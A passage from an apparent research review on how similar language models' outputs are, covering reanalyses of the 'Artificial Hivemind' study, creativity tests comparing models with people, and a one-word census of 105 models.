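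Two further tests checked whether the similarity came from narrow prompts or from their exact wording. Average similarity was only slightly lower when at least one of the three human raters thought a prompt had more than 20 reasonable answers (0.800, compared with 0.837 for the other prompts). For the second test, GPT-4.1 paraphrased 30 of the prompts. Average similarity was 0.821 between answers to the same wording and 0.781 between answers to an original prompt and its paraphrase, so the similarity doesn't depend much on a prompt's exact wording.

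### One river and many rarer images

The paper's opening figure plots 1,250 answers to a request for a metaphor about time. As first published, it described two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

For the figure, Jiang and colleagues used principal component analysis to plot the answers along the two directions in which the embeddings vary most. Each embedding has well over a thousand numbers, so answers that look close together in the plot may be far apart in other directions.

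Schaeffer and colleagues examined the claim on their own set of 750 metaphors from 15 mostly newer models and on a set that Jiang and colleagues shared, which has 2,150 metaphors from 43 of the original study's models. In the shared set, the first two directions account for only about 18% of the variance, and it takes 186 directions to reach 90%. Two tight clusters would have put most of the variance into a few directions, so this result rules them out. It doesn't show that the metaphors are diverse, because the variance in sentence embeddings normally spreads gradually over many directions.

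They next applied three clustering methods to the embeddings. The first fits a mixture of round clouds and chooses the number of clouds that best balances accuracy against complexity. The second finds dense regions separated by sparse ones. The third links each answer to its nearest neighbors and splits the resulting network at its natural breaks. On the shared collection, the methods found 42, 5 and 4 clusters, respectively.

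Cluster counts this far apart can hardly measure the number of ideas. They also depend on the settings and the number of answers. When Schaeffer and colleagues drew subsets of 750 answers from the shared collection, to match the size of their own collection, the second method gave two or three clusters and the third gave one to three. Some coarser settings gave exactly two clusters even for the full collection. Schaeffer and colleagues emphasize that the first method never gave a number near two, but someone who prefers one of the other methods could still defend the original description.

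The labels are much stronger evidence because they don't involve embeddings. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model that wrote none of the metaphors, read nearly all the answers and recorded everything each one compared time to. The results for the two collections follow.

| | 750 answers, mostly newer models | 2,150 answers, original models |
|---|---|---|
| River | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Most common image after the river | sculptor, 18.4% | thief, 4.5% |
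| Weaver or tapestry | 13.6% | 3.3% |
| Effective number of images | 6.23 | 7.11 |

The percentages can add up to more than 100 because some answers contain several images. To check the labels, the same model relabeled 100 answers from each collection in a separate run, without seeing the earlier labels. The new labels for whether an answer mentioned a river matched the earlier ones for all 100 answers from the first collection and 98 from the second. Two runs of one model could make the same mistake, but it is not hard to judge whether a metaphor mentions a river.

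Both collections therefore have one dominant image and a long tail of rare ones. The weaver ranks third or lower in both. Schaeffer and colleagues don't dispute that the answers are concentrated, and their correction makes them look more so. The effective number of images in their single-metaphor answers is 1.86, less than the 2 that two equally common images would give.

The tail also comes from a few models. In the original collection, one Qwen model that answered with brainstormed lists supplied 37% of all the images, and without it the effective number drops from 7.11 to 2.05. In the newer collection, 26 of the 37 images appear only in answers that offer several metaphors, and only 5 of the 15 models wrote such answers. The other models nearly always respond with a river when asked for one metaphor.

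Schaeffer and colleagues think the shape matters because it affects the remedy. They argue that if models could produce only two images, developers would have to change the models to get a third. Since dozens of other images already appear without a special request, a better prompt might bring them out. It is reasonable to think a better prompt could help, but the argument about models limited to two images is doubtful. Answers to one prompt show what a model tends to write for that prompt, so finding only two images wouldn't prove that the model couldn't write a third.

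The river answers also make a range of claims, such as that no moment can be kept or that time wears everything down. In the original collection, the labels distinguish 139 claims about time among the river metaphors, with an effective number of about 33. Readers who care mainly about the image will find these answers monotonous, but those more interested in the thought may not.

Time was also an unusually favorable example for the Hivemind claim. Schaeffer and colleagues chose 11 other topics in advance and asked the same 15 models for metaphors about each. The average similarity among one model's answers was highest for time, at 0.854, and lowest for food, at 0.741. In a separate analysis that labeled the answers by idea, the most common idea accounted for 68% of the answers about time but only 23% of those about nature.

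### How similar two different ideas already are

Jiang and colleagues used the similarity of answers to different prompts, which is between 0.1 and 0.2, as the baseline for their averages. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated that measurement and got a median of about 0.11, with only one pair of answers in 2,000 above 0.8.

They object that almost anyone's answers to the same prompt would exceed this null. The null might pair a blurb for an invented religion with a paragraph about what would happen if the air contained twice as much oxygen. Two people's blurbs for the religion would be far more alike than that pair, even if their ideas were completely different.

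A more demanding null is the similarity of two answers to the same prompt that use different ideas, such as a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated it from the original models' answers in two ways. For 50 prompts, they grouped the answers by their embeddings and compared answers from different groups. This is partly circular, because they measured the same similarities that defined the groups. So for 15 of the prompts, they also had Claude Fable 5 assign each of 100 answers to one core idea from the text alone, and compared answers with different ideas.

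| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different groups of embeddings | 0.723 | 61% | 32% |
| Same prompt, different labeled ideas | 0.703 | 54% | 20% |

Answers to one prompt that express different ideas typically have a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 by both methods. Most of the gap between 0.11 and 0.8 is therefore not due to repeated ideas. Similarity is also only a modest guide to whether two answers share an idea. A random pair with the same idea has a higher similarity than a random pair with different ideas about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

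The null, meaning the typical similarity of different ideas, also varies between prompts, from 0.26 for one to 0.90 for another. For the second prompt, an average of 0.85 would indicate unusual variety, so a single threshold for all 100 prompts cannot separate repetitive answers from varied ones.

Part of the original finding holds under the stricter null. Jiang and colleagues report that 61.2% of pairs of answers had a similarity above 0.8 when a model generated them under a setting meant to increase variety. That is 1.9 times the share for pairs from different groups of embeddings and 3.1 times the share for pairs with different labeled ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the convergence is real but smaller than the original comparison suggested.

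The factor of two to three is less certain than it looks, because the 61.2% may not be a share of pairs. Jiang and colleagues call it that in their text, but their chart's caption refers to averages for each prompt. If the figure counts averages, it should be compared with the share of prompts where answers with different ideas have a typical similarity above 0.8. That share is 22% by the first method and 7% by the second, so the ratios would be about 2.8 and 9. The 7% is a single prompt out of 15, so the larger ratio deserves little weight. In either reading, the models' answers are more alike than answers with different ideas would be.

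The stricter null may also be too strict because it is based only on models' answers. If models share a way of phrasing things, two of their answers will be similar even when the ideas differ, and the null will include some of the sameness it should help detect. The same would happen if models' less common ideas stayed close to the usual one, such as a glacier or a tide instead of a river. Schaeffer and colleagues looked for an effect of style in answers to different prompts. Two answers by the same model were hardly more similar (0.111) than two by different models (0.109), so style contributes very little when the topics differ. It could contribute more when the topic is the same, but measuring how much would require texts by people.

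Even with a perfect null, the average would not show how similarity is distributed among the answers. Ten metaphors with a similarity of 0.82 between every pair would have the same mean as pool A, which contains eight river metaphors.

### Eight models among the fifty closest answers

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether answers from different models are interchangeable. For each prompt, they pooled the 1,250 answers from 25 models, selected the 50 most similar to each other, and counted how many models had written them. If every model had its own characteristic answer, the 50 closest answers would all come from a single model. The average count was about 8, and for some prompts it was above 10. They interpreted this as strong convergence.

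Schaeffer and colleagues consider this the best-designed measurement in the paper but point out that it has only one reference value. They supply another by asking how many models would appear if the answers carried no trace of who wrote them. The 50 closest answers would then be like 50 drawn at random. The chance that such a draw misses all 50 answers by a given model is

C(1200, 50) / C(1250, 50) ≈ 0.125

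where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Each model therefore appears with a probability of 0.875, and the expected count is 25 × 0.875, or about 22.

The observed 8 is closer to 1 than to 22, so the models are far from interchangeable by this measure. But the figure of 22 is only a rough guide, because the 50 closest answers are not a random draw. One very repetitive model could fill most of the 50 places with near-copies of one sentence, which would keep the count low even if the other models' answers were thoroughly mixed. The count also covers only 50 of the 1,250 answers, those in the most crowded part of the pool. Interpreting it properly would require the same count for 25 sources known to be diverse, such as 25 people who had each written 50 answers, and nobody has collected that.

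### Changing the sampler and changing the request

Jiang and colleagues used min-p, a method of choosing words that is meant to increase variety. With their setting, it discards any word less than a tenth as likely as the most likely one, so more words remain when the probabilities are closer together. This allows a higher temperature, in this case 2.0, with less risk of gibberish.

With min-p, 61.2% of the similarities exceeded 0.8 and 81% exceeded 0.7. If these are averages for each model and prompt, the corresponding figures under the ordinary settings were 79% and about 92%, so the answers became somewhat more varied. Most were still very similar. Jiang and colleagues originally concluded that developers needed to preserve diversity during training and that users shouldn't have to find the right settings themselves.

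Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the failure of one sampling method is not evidence about other ways of using a trained model, and that the paper contains no test of a change in training. They also doubt that min-p was a fair test, because it may not increase diversity in general. In an earlier reanalysis of human ratings collected by min-p's developers, Schaeffer and two co-authors found no advantage over ordinary sampling in quality or diversity.

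They then tested an easier change, rewording the request. The original was "Write a metaphor about" followed by a topic. Of the five alternatives, one asked for a "creative" metaphor, one for an original metaphor without clichés, and one for a metaphor inspired by an unexpected field. Another told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. The last told it to consider what most language models would write and then do something else. All 15 models answered every wording 50 times for each of the 12 topics.

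One of the measures was Rao's quadratic entropy, the average distance over all pairs. For K answers with embeddings yᵢ of length 1, it is

Q = (1/K²) × Σ (1 − cos(yᵢ, yⱼ)), summed over all i and j

which also equals 1 minus the squared length of the average embedding. For a set of 50 answers, leaving out each answer's zero distance from itself gives a mean pairwise similarity of 1 − (50/49)Q. Under the original wording, Q within a single model averaged 0.191, which corresponds to a mean similarity of 0.805. The mostly newer models are thus about as repetitive by this measure as those that Jiang and colleagues tested, although the prompts were different.

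Another measure was effective rank, which applies the formula for the effective number to directions in the embedding space. If pᵢ is the share of the variance that lies along direction i,

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If one direction has 80% of the variance and two others have 10% each, the effective rank is about 1.9, by the same arithmetic as for pool A. Effective rank depends only on how evenly the variance is divided among the directions, so shrinking all the differences between answers to a tenth of their size would leave it unchanged. Within single models, for example, time was the least diverse of the 12 topics by Rao's measure but the second most diverse by effective rank, because the small differences among the river metaphors point in many directions.

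The poet wording had the largest effect on the embeddings. Its results, averaged over the topics, were as follows.

| | Original wording | Poet wording |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank, one model | 17.4 | 28.9 |
| Effective rank, all models together | 43.7 | 120.2 |
| Rao's quadratic entropy, all models together | 0.341 | 0.443 |
| Most common idea, share of classifiable answers | 48% | 34% |
| Effective number of ideas | 3.34 | 3.99 |

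The near tripling of effective rank is the most striking result but the hardest to interpret, because many small differences in phrasing could produce it. The change in Rao's measure is easier to understand. It means the average similarity in the pooled answers fell from about 0.66 to 0.56, a substantial drop for an average of this kind. Length does not explain these results, because the poet wording produced shorter answers.

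Whether the models had more ideas is much less clear. Claude Fable 5 labeled the core ideas in 100 answers for each topic under the original wording, the poet wording and the wording about other models. The most common idea was less dominant under both rewordings. The effective number of ideas rose slightly, but chance could easily explain the rise (the lowest p-value was 0.39).

However, this labeling could easily have missed new ideas. An idea counted only if at least 10 of the 100 answers expressed it, so no topic could have more than ten ideas, and an image that appeared once was not counted. The share of answers that fitted none of the counted ideas rose from 20% to about 40%. Those answers might contain dozens of new metaphors or simply be hard to classify. So neither the flat count nor the wider spread of the embeddings is good evidence about whether rewording adds ideas.

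By Rao's measure, rewording also didn't generally move the models further apart. The distance between different models' average answers rose by 4% with one of the new wordings and fell by 3% to 12% with the other four. A user of one model would see more variety, but switching to another model would add little more variety than it did before. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't measure whether the reworded requests produced better or worse metaphors.

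The result still refutes the strong claim that only retraining can make the answers measurably more varied. It is also compatible with the paraphrase test, where similarity hardly changed, because the paraphrases kept the original request while the new wordings explicitly asked for originality. Such instructions don't always work, though, as Mozo Quesada and colleagues found when they told models to avoid clichéd names.

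### The paper's revised claims

The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* is more cautious than the earlier one on several of these points. It now describes visually prominent regions in the plot of time metaphors instead of two clusters. It also acknowledges that the comparison with answers to different prompts is not a matched baseline, and it states its conclusion about training less strongly.

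The new description of the plot is accurate but much weaker. The regions are visible, but the plot doesn't show whether they correspond to ideas. The change to the baseline matters more. With that change, the 79% and the range from 0.71 to 0.82 still describe how similar the answers are, but they no longer show by themselves that the answers are too similar.

The remaining disagreement is narrower than the name "Artificial Hivemind" suggests. Schaeffer and colleagues reproduced the high similarity within models, found the river metaphor more dominant than the original description implied, and accept that some convergence remains under their stricter null. They say the published evidence doesn't establish that the Hivemind is real, and that they haven't settled the question either. Jiang and colleagues describe a threat to the variety of human expression, but neither team measured how varied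 human answers to these prompts are.

### People answering the same prompts

A matched human baseline would consist of many people's answers to the same prompts, in the same format and at about the same length. It would show how much of the 0.8 similarity comes from the task itself, and whether the models compare time to a river about as often as people do or much more often.

The main difficulty is finding people who write the answers themselves. Crowd workers can paste a prompt into a chatbot, and if many did, models would look as varied as people. Schaeffer and colleagues suspected this had happened in their small pilot. They recommend attention checks and verifying where each answer came from, which adds to the cost of every response.

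Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, worked around the problem by using existing answers that volunteers had written for OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations for training chatbots. They selected 390 prompts in 13 languages, most with at least three human answers, and collected 50 answers to each prompt from 23 models with publicly available weights. They used the same embedding model as Jiang and colleagues. The average similarity was 0.857 between answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from different models, and 0.657 between answers from different people.

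The fairest of these comparisons is between different models and different people, because one person can't answer the same question afresh 50 times. That gap is 0.093, less than half the 0.200 gap between one model and different people. Davey and colleagues defend the larger comparison because people normally hear from many other people but may all consult the same model. That is a reasonable way to estimate the effect of a popular chatbot, but it doesn't show that a model is more repetitive than an individual writer.

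The human answers averaged 585 characters and the models' answers 2,337, which could affect their similarity. When the researchers cut every answer to 500 characters and used a second embedding model, the gap in similarity between one model's answers and different people's answers fell only from 0.143 to 0.134. They didn't repeat the fairer comparison, between different models and different people, with other embedding models. In Basque, the result of that comparison was reversed, and people's answers were more alike than different models' answers. Some of the smallest models wrote incoherent text in Basque, which makes answers less similar without making them usefully diverse.

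The human figure of 0.657 is also below the 0.70 to 0.72 that Schaeffer and colleagues found for models' answers with different ideas. This hints that their null includes some similarity specific to models, although the prompts, languages and lengths differ.

These results make it more likely that the models' answers to the Infinity-Chat prompts are also more alike than people's would be. But Davey and colleagues used other prompts and had only about three human answers to each. That is enough for an average over many prompts, but far too few to show how common one image is in answers to a single prompt. If half of all people compared time to a river, all three answers would do so one time in eight, and if 80% did, all three would do so about half the time. Finding out whether models compare time to a river more often than people do would take answers to that prompt from dozens of people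 writing without a model's help.

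## Whether different models give different answers

If everyone who brainstorms with ChatGPT gets the same few ideas, some of them could switch to Claude or Gemini. That would help only if models from different companies give different answers. Jiang and colleagues found that answers from different companies' models were very similar, but they had no human answers to the same prompts for comparison.

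Psychologists' creativity tests make the comparison easier, because the answers are short and people can take the same tests. Wenger and Kenett gave three of these tests to people and to models from several companies (*We're Different, We're the Same*, 2025; revised as *Large language models are homogeneously creative*, PNAS Nexus, 2026). Individually, the models scored about as well as the people, but the models' answers were much more alike than the people's.

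### Uses for a brick and ten unrelated words

The Alternate Uses Task is to list unusual uses for an everyday object. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* gives the example of a brick, for which building a house is a typical use and a paperweight is a more creative one. The Divergent Association Task is to name ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. In the third test, Forward Flow, people start from a given word and keep writing down the next word that comes to mind. Duke University's *LLMs Are Different. LLMs Are the Same* gives an example that goes from "fire" to "zebra" by way of "candle", "honey" and "bee".

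Researchers normally score each person's answers for originality, and Wenger and Kenett automated this with single-word embeddings. In the Alternate Uses Task, a use scores higher the further its words are from the name of the object. In the Divergent Association Task, the score is the average cosine distance over all 45 pairs of the ten words listed. A list that includes "violin", "glacier" and "tax" would score high, and if every model gave that same list, they would all get the same high score.

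Wenger and Kenett measured how alike the lists were by joining each respondent's answers to a prompt into one text, removing very common words and computing an embedding. A population's variability is the average cosine distance between its members' embeddings, over all pairs of members and all prompts. Each model and each person supplied one list per prompt, so the study compares different models with different people. Davey and colleagues' study also made this kind of comparison, which was the fairer of its two.

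Wenger and Kenett recruited 114 people online and removed 12 who seemed to be bots. They tested 22 models, but their main comparison includes only seven, one from each developer, such as GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3 70B. Comparing all 22, many of which are Llama and Phi models, could have made models in general look more alike than they are.

| | Originality, models | Originality, people | Variability, models | Variability, people | Effect size for variability |
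|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate Uses | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 | 2.2 |
| Forward Flow | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 | 2.0 |
| Divergent Association | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 | 1.4 |

The effect size is the difference between the two averages divided by the pooled standard deviation, and researchers conventionally call 0.8 large. The models were slightly more original than the people on two tests and less original on the third, but they varied far less on all three.

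The p-values are less informative than the effect sizes. For Alternate Uses, p is about 10⁻⁸⁰, but seven models make only 21 pairs, which are not independent because each model appears in six of them. The evidence about models in general comes from seven systems released in 2024.

### How much of the gap is phrasing

The models' first lists of uses contained longer phrases than the people's, which could have made the models' answers look more alike. Wenger and Kenett reworded the prompt until the models gave one-word answers about as often as people did, but this raised the models' variability only from 0.427 to 0.459. When they then discarded every use longer than one word, the models' variability rose to 0.708 and the people's to 0.850. The difference was still clear, with an effect size of 1.1.

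Wenger and Kenett conclude that the models' ideas are alike, not just their phrasing. The test with single words supports this, but it also cut the gap from 0.279 to 0.142. Phrasing may account for some of the original gap, although discarding the longer uses also removed many ideas.

The instructions also differed, since the people had to list "creative uses" and the models had to list "uses". Wenger and Kenett partly addressed this by changing the system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's request. Telling the models to be imaginative raised their variability from 0.459 to 0.503. Telling them that they were about to take a creativity test, and would receive $200 for the highest score, raised it to 0.576. Wenger and Kenett describe the improvement as slight, but the creativity-test prompt closed about 42% of the gap with people. Telling the models to be bland and generic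 also raised their variability, to 0.492, so some of the gain may come from any unusual instruction.

Higher temperatures also made the answers more varied, but *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the answers soon turned into gibberish.

Wenger and Kenett compared the people's answers with answers that other researchers had collected in person before chatbots became common. The earlier answers were somewhat more varied for Alternate Uses and somewhat less varied for the other two tests, so cheating with chatbots probably didn't distort the result much.

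However, *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* points out that the classic tests are older than the models and may be in their training data. If several models learned the same published uses for a fork, their lists of uses would be more alike than their answers to a new task.

### Switching companies

Wenger and Kenett also compared five Llama models, all from Meta, using ten objects. Their average distance was 0.441, almost the same as the 0.445 for models from different developers (p = 0.41). By this measure, switching to another company's model adds hardly any more variety than switching to another model from the same company. Dolan reports that in the published version, models from the same company were more alike than models in general, so the choice of company may matter a little.

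Mixing models gave more encouraging results in a study of product ideas. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) asked for products that college students might buy for under $50. The average distance between ideas was 0.763 when they were pooled from four companies' models and 0.773 when they came from people, a difference that could be due to chance. But the most varied single model reached 0.756, so mixing added little over using that model alone.

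The models in that study wrote their ideas in batches of 100, which probably helped them avoid repeating themselves. When GPT-4o wrote each idea in a separate conversation, the average distance dropped from 0.679 to 0.452. This is closer to what happens when people each ask a chatbot for one idea, because the model has no access to what it has already suggested to the others.

### Three years of releases

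All seven models in Wenger and Kenett's main comparison are now old. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, including Wenger, 2026) examined whether newer models are more or less alike. It tested 68 models that 12 developers released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model did the Alternate Uses Task for ten objects and answered the 100 Infinity-Chat prompts from the Hivemind study.

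The models came out in 27 different months, which the researchers divided in order into nine bins of three. The early bins cover more time because releases were rarer then. Within each bin, the researchers compared only models from different developers, averaging the cosine distance between two models' answers over all the prompts. They then fitted a straight line to these distances against bin number. Because some developers release many more models than others, they did this 1,000 times, each time choosing one model per family at random from each bin.

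For Alternate Uses, the average distance fell from about 0.50 in the first bin to below 0.40 in the last. For the Infinity-Chat prompts, it fell from about 0.34 to just above 0.32, mostly since 2025. The median slope was −0.0139 per bin for Alternate Uses and −0.0017 for Infinity-Chat, and all 1,000 lines sloped downward for both sets of prompts.

The 1,000 lines agree, so the decline doesn't depend on which model represents each family. But the lines all reuse the same answers, so they aren't independent evidence of the decline. Patel and colleagues also found that the most influential data points were in the earliest bins, which contain few models. Unusual lists from a handful of old models could therefore account for much of the slope.

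Each model answered each prompt only once, which makes the decline harder to interpret. Let m_A and m_B be the average embeddings of all the answers that models A and B might give to a prompt. The expected distance between one answer from each is

1 − m_A · m_B = 1 − ‖m_A‖ ‖m_B‖ cos(m_A, m_B)

The more a model's answers vary, the shorter its average embedding. If two models' average embeddings have a cosine of 0.7 and a length of 0.90 each, the expected distance between their answers is 0.43. If each model's answers become more repetitive and the lengths rise to 0.95, the distance falls to 0.37, even though the models' typical answers are no closer together. Part of the decline could therefore come from each model becoming more repetitive. Either way, two people who each ask a different model once get more similar answers.

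Patel and colleagues also didn't control for length. When Wenger and Kenett reworded their prompt to get shorter answers, the average distance changed by 0.03, nearly a third of the decline Patel and colleagues found. If newer models write longer lists, length could explain some of the decline. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), which compared research hypotheses from 12 models, provides some evidence against this explanation. Models that wrote longer hypotheses repeated themselves more (correlations of 0.74 and 0.68 in two collections), but length was only weakly related to how closely a model's hypotheses resembled those of other models (0.32 and 0.27).

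The decline on everyday requests is very small. Patel and colleagues also didn't collect human answers, so their results are evidence about whether models are becoming more alike, but not about how far they are from human variety.

### One word from 105 models

Length and phrasing matter much less if every answer is a single word. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 prompts (which the study calls categories), such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." All but one named a kind of thing, and the other was "Pick a word." Each model answered each prompt eight times, in separate conversations. Parikh merged plurals and variant spellings, then counted exact matches. This avoids the objection that Schaeffer and colleagues raised about embeddings, since two different trees can't count as the same answer just because both are trees.

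"Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees, "hammer" 95% for tools, and "rose" 92% for flowers. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer had a share of at least 80%, and in the median category the most common answer had 58%. Answers varied more in categories without an obvious example, such as virtues, where the most common answer was "honesty" with 23%. When the models could choose any word, 372 of the 816 answers (46%) were "serendipity".

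The most common answer had an average share of 64% among the 87 models from major developers, compared with 56% among the other 18, so small or unusual models aren't responsible for the high share.

To score each model, Parikh calculates how surprising its answers are in light of everyone else's. For an answer a,

surprisal(a) = −log₂ [(c(a) + 1) / (N + V)]

Here c(a) is the number of times the other models gave answer a, N is the total number of their answers, and V is the number of different answers in the category, including the model's own. Adding 1 to the count prevents an infinite score for an answer that no other model gave.

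Suppose the other 104 models give 832 answers to the tree prompt, of which 790 are "oak", and there are ten different answers in all. The surprisal of "oak" is −log₂(791/842), or 0.09 bits. An answer that no other model gave, such as "juniper", has a surprisal of −log₂(1/842), or 9.72 bits. A model that says "oak" seven times and "juniper" once therefore averages 1.29 bits on the tree prompt.

A model's overall score is the average over all its answers. Each additional bit means its answers are typically half as common among the other models. Scores range from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Microsoft's Phi-4. A high score isn't always a sign of creativity, since some of Phi-4's unusual answers, such as "barometer" for a type of weather, didn't fit the category.

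### The runner-up and the commonest word

Models that avoid the most common answer usually agree on the next one. Of the condiments named other than ketchup, 91% were mustard, and of the inventors named other than Edison, 95% were Tesla. In an earlier version of the census, Parikh asked 44 of the models for "an unusual fruit." This raised the number of different fruits from 4 to 12, but durian became the new favorite, with 44% of the answers.

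The models' favorite answer is usually not the one that is most frequent in ordinary text. Parikh compared the answers with a large list of word frequencies, and the favorite was the answer with the highest frequency on that list in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is more frequent than "carrot" in ordinary text, yet it made up only 4 of 828 vegetables. "Serendipity" ranks 113th in frequency among the 122 different words that the models picked. If models had chosen among the observed answers in proportion to their frequency in ordinary text, the favorites would have had an average share of 12% instead of 63%.

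Word frequency still has some influence, since within categories models tended to choose frequent words more often than rare ones, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. But it doesn't explain which word they choose most often or why they choose it so much more often than the others.

Wenger's explanation, quoted by Duke University, is that commercial models have all learned from roughly the same data, the text of the internet. Parikh's tests of publicly available models partly fit this explanation. Before any post-training, these models already ranked the favorite answer first among the leading candidates in 56% to 68% of the categories, compared with 17% by chance. The largest shift toward the common answers came during supervised fine-tuning, the post-training stage in which a model learns from example answers. In one OLMo model, average surprisal fell from 5.88 bits to 2.44 at this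 stage and changed little afterward. Some of that drop reflects the model learning to answer questions at all.

The OLMo model never picked "serendipity" in 199 attempts before post-training. It picked the word 14% of the time after supervised fine-tuning but only 2% after the last stage. Hamilton and Mimno found the reverse for their eleven story words, which were more concentrated in the data for the later stages. A single stage of training therefore doesn't seem to explain every choice that models share.

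### Less varied than American students in 2004

Parikh compared the models with American undergraduates who had listed members of various categories around 2004. The students listed as many as they could, but Parikh used only their first answers. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories that the two studies share. On average, the models' most common answer made up 69% of their responses, compared with 36% for the students. Only 31% of the students named an oak first.

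One exception was countries. Two thirds of the students named the United States, their own country, which the models almost never did.

Comparing eight answers from each model with one from each student is not quite fair, so Parikh also counted only each model's most frequent answer in the 14 categories with complete human data. The most common answer then made up 75% of the models' answers and 34% of the students'. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for the students.

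The students were a narrow group, so a broader sample of people would probably have varied even more. But the models gave their most common answers unusually often in the shared categories, which may make the difference larger than it would be in other categories.

Nearly all of the models' votes (92%) went to answers that at least one student also gave, but the models and the students had the same favorite in only 5 of the 14 categories. As with their lighthouse keepers, the models' answers cover a small part of the human range, and their favorite is often not the most typical human answer.

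### Whether newer models are more alike

Patel and colleagues conclude that models may be converging over time, while Parikh finds no trend across all the major developers. Parikh ordered 58 models from six developers by release within each developer's lineage. Newer models tended to have lower surprisal, meaning they gave more common answers (rank correlation −0.27, p = 0.042). But this ordering mixes different tiers of model, from small, cheap ones to flagships. When Parikh compared models only within the same tier, the correlation shrank to −0.12, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.42).

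This weak average combines opposite changes. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models gave more common answers over successive releases. Claude models did too at first, falling from 2.29 bits for Claude 3 Haiku to 1.00 for Opus 4.5. In the fifth generation, scores rose to 1.76 for Fable 5, 1.67 for Opus 5 and 1.98 for Sonnet 5.5, but only to between 1.19 and 1.35 for three other Claude models. Without Claude, the correlation within tiers is −0.40 (p = 0.014), but Parikh decided to leave Claude out only after seeing the results.

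The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Four of Parikh's six lineages narrowed, and Patel and colleagues found a tiny decline on everyday requests. The clearest conflict is between the large decline for Alternate Uses and the weak overall trend in the census, and several differences between the studies could explain it.

Patel and colleagues balanced their sample by model family but not by tier. If the mix of small and large models changed over the years, that change could have produced part of their trend, as it seems to have done in the census before Parikh separated the tiers. They could easily test this by reanalyzing their data within tiers, but they don't report doing so.

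The reference group also differs. Patel and colleagues compare models released at about the same time, while Parikh compares each model with the whole panel, which includes many recent models. A model from 2023 could closely match its contemporaries and still have a high surprisal because newer models favor other words. Giving three periods equal weight hardly changed Parikh's ranking of the models (rank correlation with the original: 0.986), but this check doesn't measure how similar models from the same period are to each other.

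Embeddings and exact matches can also give opposite impressions of the same model. In a pilot, Parikh used embeddings to measure the similarity of longer answers, and Baidu's Ernie 4.5 looked like the clearest outlier, but the difference came from its wordiness and formatting. When it had to answer in one word, it was more conventional than most models, and every answer it gave also came from at least one other model.

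Another possible cause is reasoning, the intermediate text that many newer models write before they answer. Parikh could turn reasoning off for 25 models. Their average surprisal was 1.54 bits with the usual settings and 2.10 bits without reasoning, and 22 of the 25 gave more common answers when they reasoned. If newer models in the other study reasoned more often than older ones, some of the convergence it found may come from a setting that developers or users could change.

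Two other studies of change over time had different results. In one, Terwiesch and colleagues found that nearly all of the later models they tested, released up to February 2025, produced more varied product ideas than the March 2023 version of GPT-4. One exception was o3-mini, which kept proposing desk organizers. These figures measure variety within each model, so they could rise even while different models became more alike.

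Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, compared the opening paragraphs of news articles by models from 2023 with those by newer models. The newer models used less varied grammar and a much less varied choice of word types, while human journalists' writing hardly changed between 2023 and 2025. However, the older models were base models and only the newer ones had gone through post-training, so the comparison can't separate the effect of post-training from that of time.

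Together, the studies make it likely that several major developers' models have become more alike on some tasks, but they don't show that every new generation will narrow further. Much depends on decisions during training. For example, two versions of DeepSeek V3 share the same original base model, but the March 2025 version scored 1.61 bits in the census and the later V3.2 scored 3.23, the third highest of all 105 models. Much of that difference came from greater randomness in V3.2's word choices, since the gap was smaller when Parikh set the temperature to zero.

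### From single words to stories

Parikh repeated the prompts without the one-word limit to check whether it had caused the agreement. When asked for a tree, models still named the oak first in 95% of their answers. The limit did matter for categories of people. Picasso was the most common painter with the limit, and Vincent van Gogh was the most common without it. The ranking of the models also changed considerably (the rank correlation was 0.58), and people who want help with a novel rarely ask for the name of a tree. The census is therefore better evidence about which answers are common than about which model a writer should choose.

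A story also combines many choices. If it needed ten independent choices and a model made the most common one 58% of the time, as in the median category, only about one story in 230 would have the common choice in all ten. A typical story would still contain five or six common choices, so readers might find the stories familiar even though no two were the same. In real stories the choices aren't independent, since a lighthouse, for example, makes a keeper much more likely.

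In Hamilton and Mimno's study, stories from different models often had different heroes but the same lighthouse setting. Thennal D K and Hatzel found that different models' stories were similar even when names and settings were ignored, so changing models seems more likely to change details than the general course of a story.

Studies of other longer texts are consistent with this, although they are harder to interpret. *Same Lesson, Different Story* (2026) found average similarities of 0.78 to 0.88 between narratives that different model families wrote from proverbs. Some of that similarity comes from the task, because the proverb fixes the lesson of each narrative. In *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which tested marketing ideas, different models' answers differed more when the prompt asked for "wild ideas" than for ordinary ones. How much a user gains by consulting several models may therefore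 depend on the request.

*Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) found that models also differ noticeably in stylistic features such as sentence length and vocabulary richness, but less than human speakers differ from each other. The census can't detect these differences because its answers are only one word long.

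## Similarity between writers who use AI

A model that produces similar outputs doesn't necessarily make its users' writing similar, because people can reject a suggestion, combine it with their own ideas, or rewrite most of it. To find out how much of the similarity remains, researchers have some people write with a model's help and others without it, then measure how similar different writers' texts are within each group.

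### 293 stories of eight sentences

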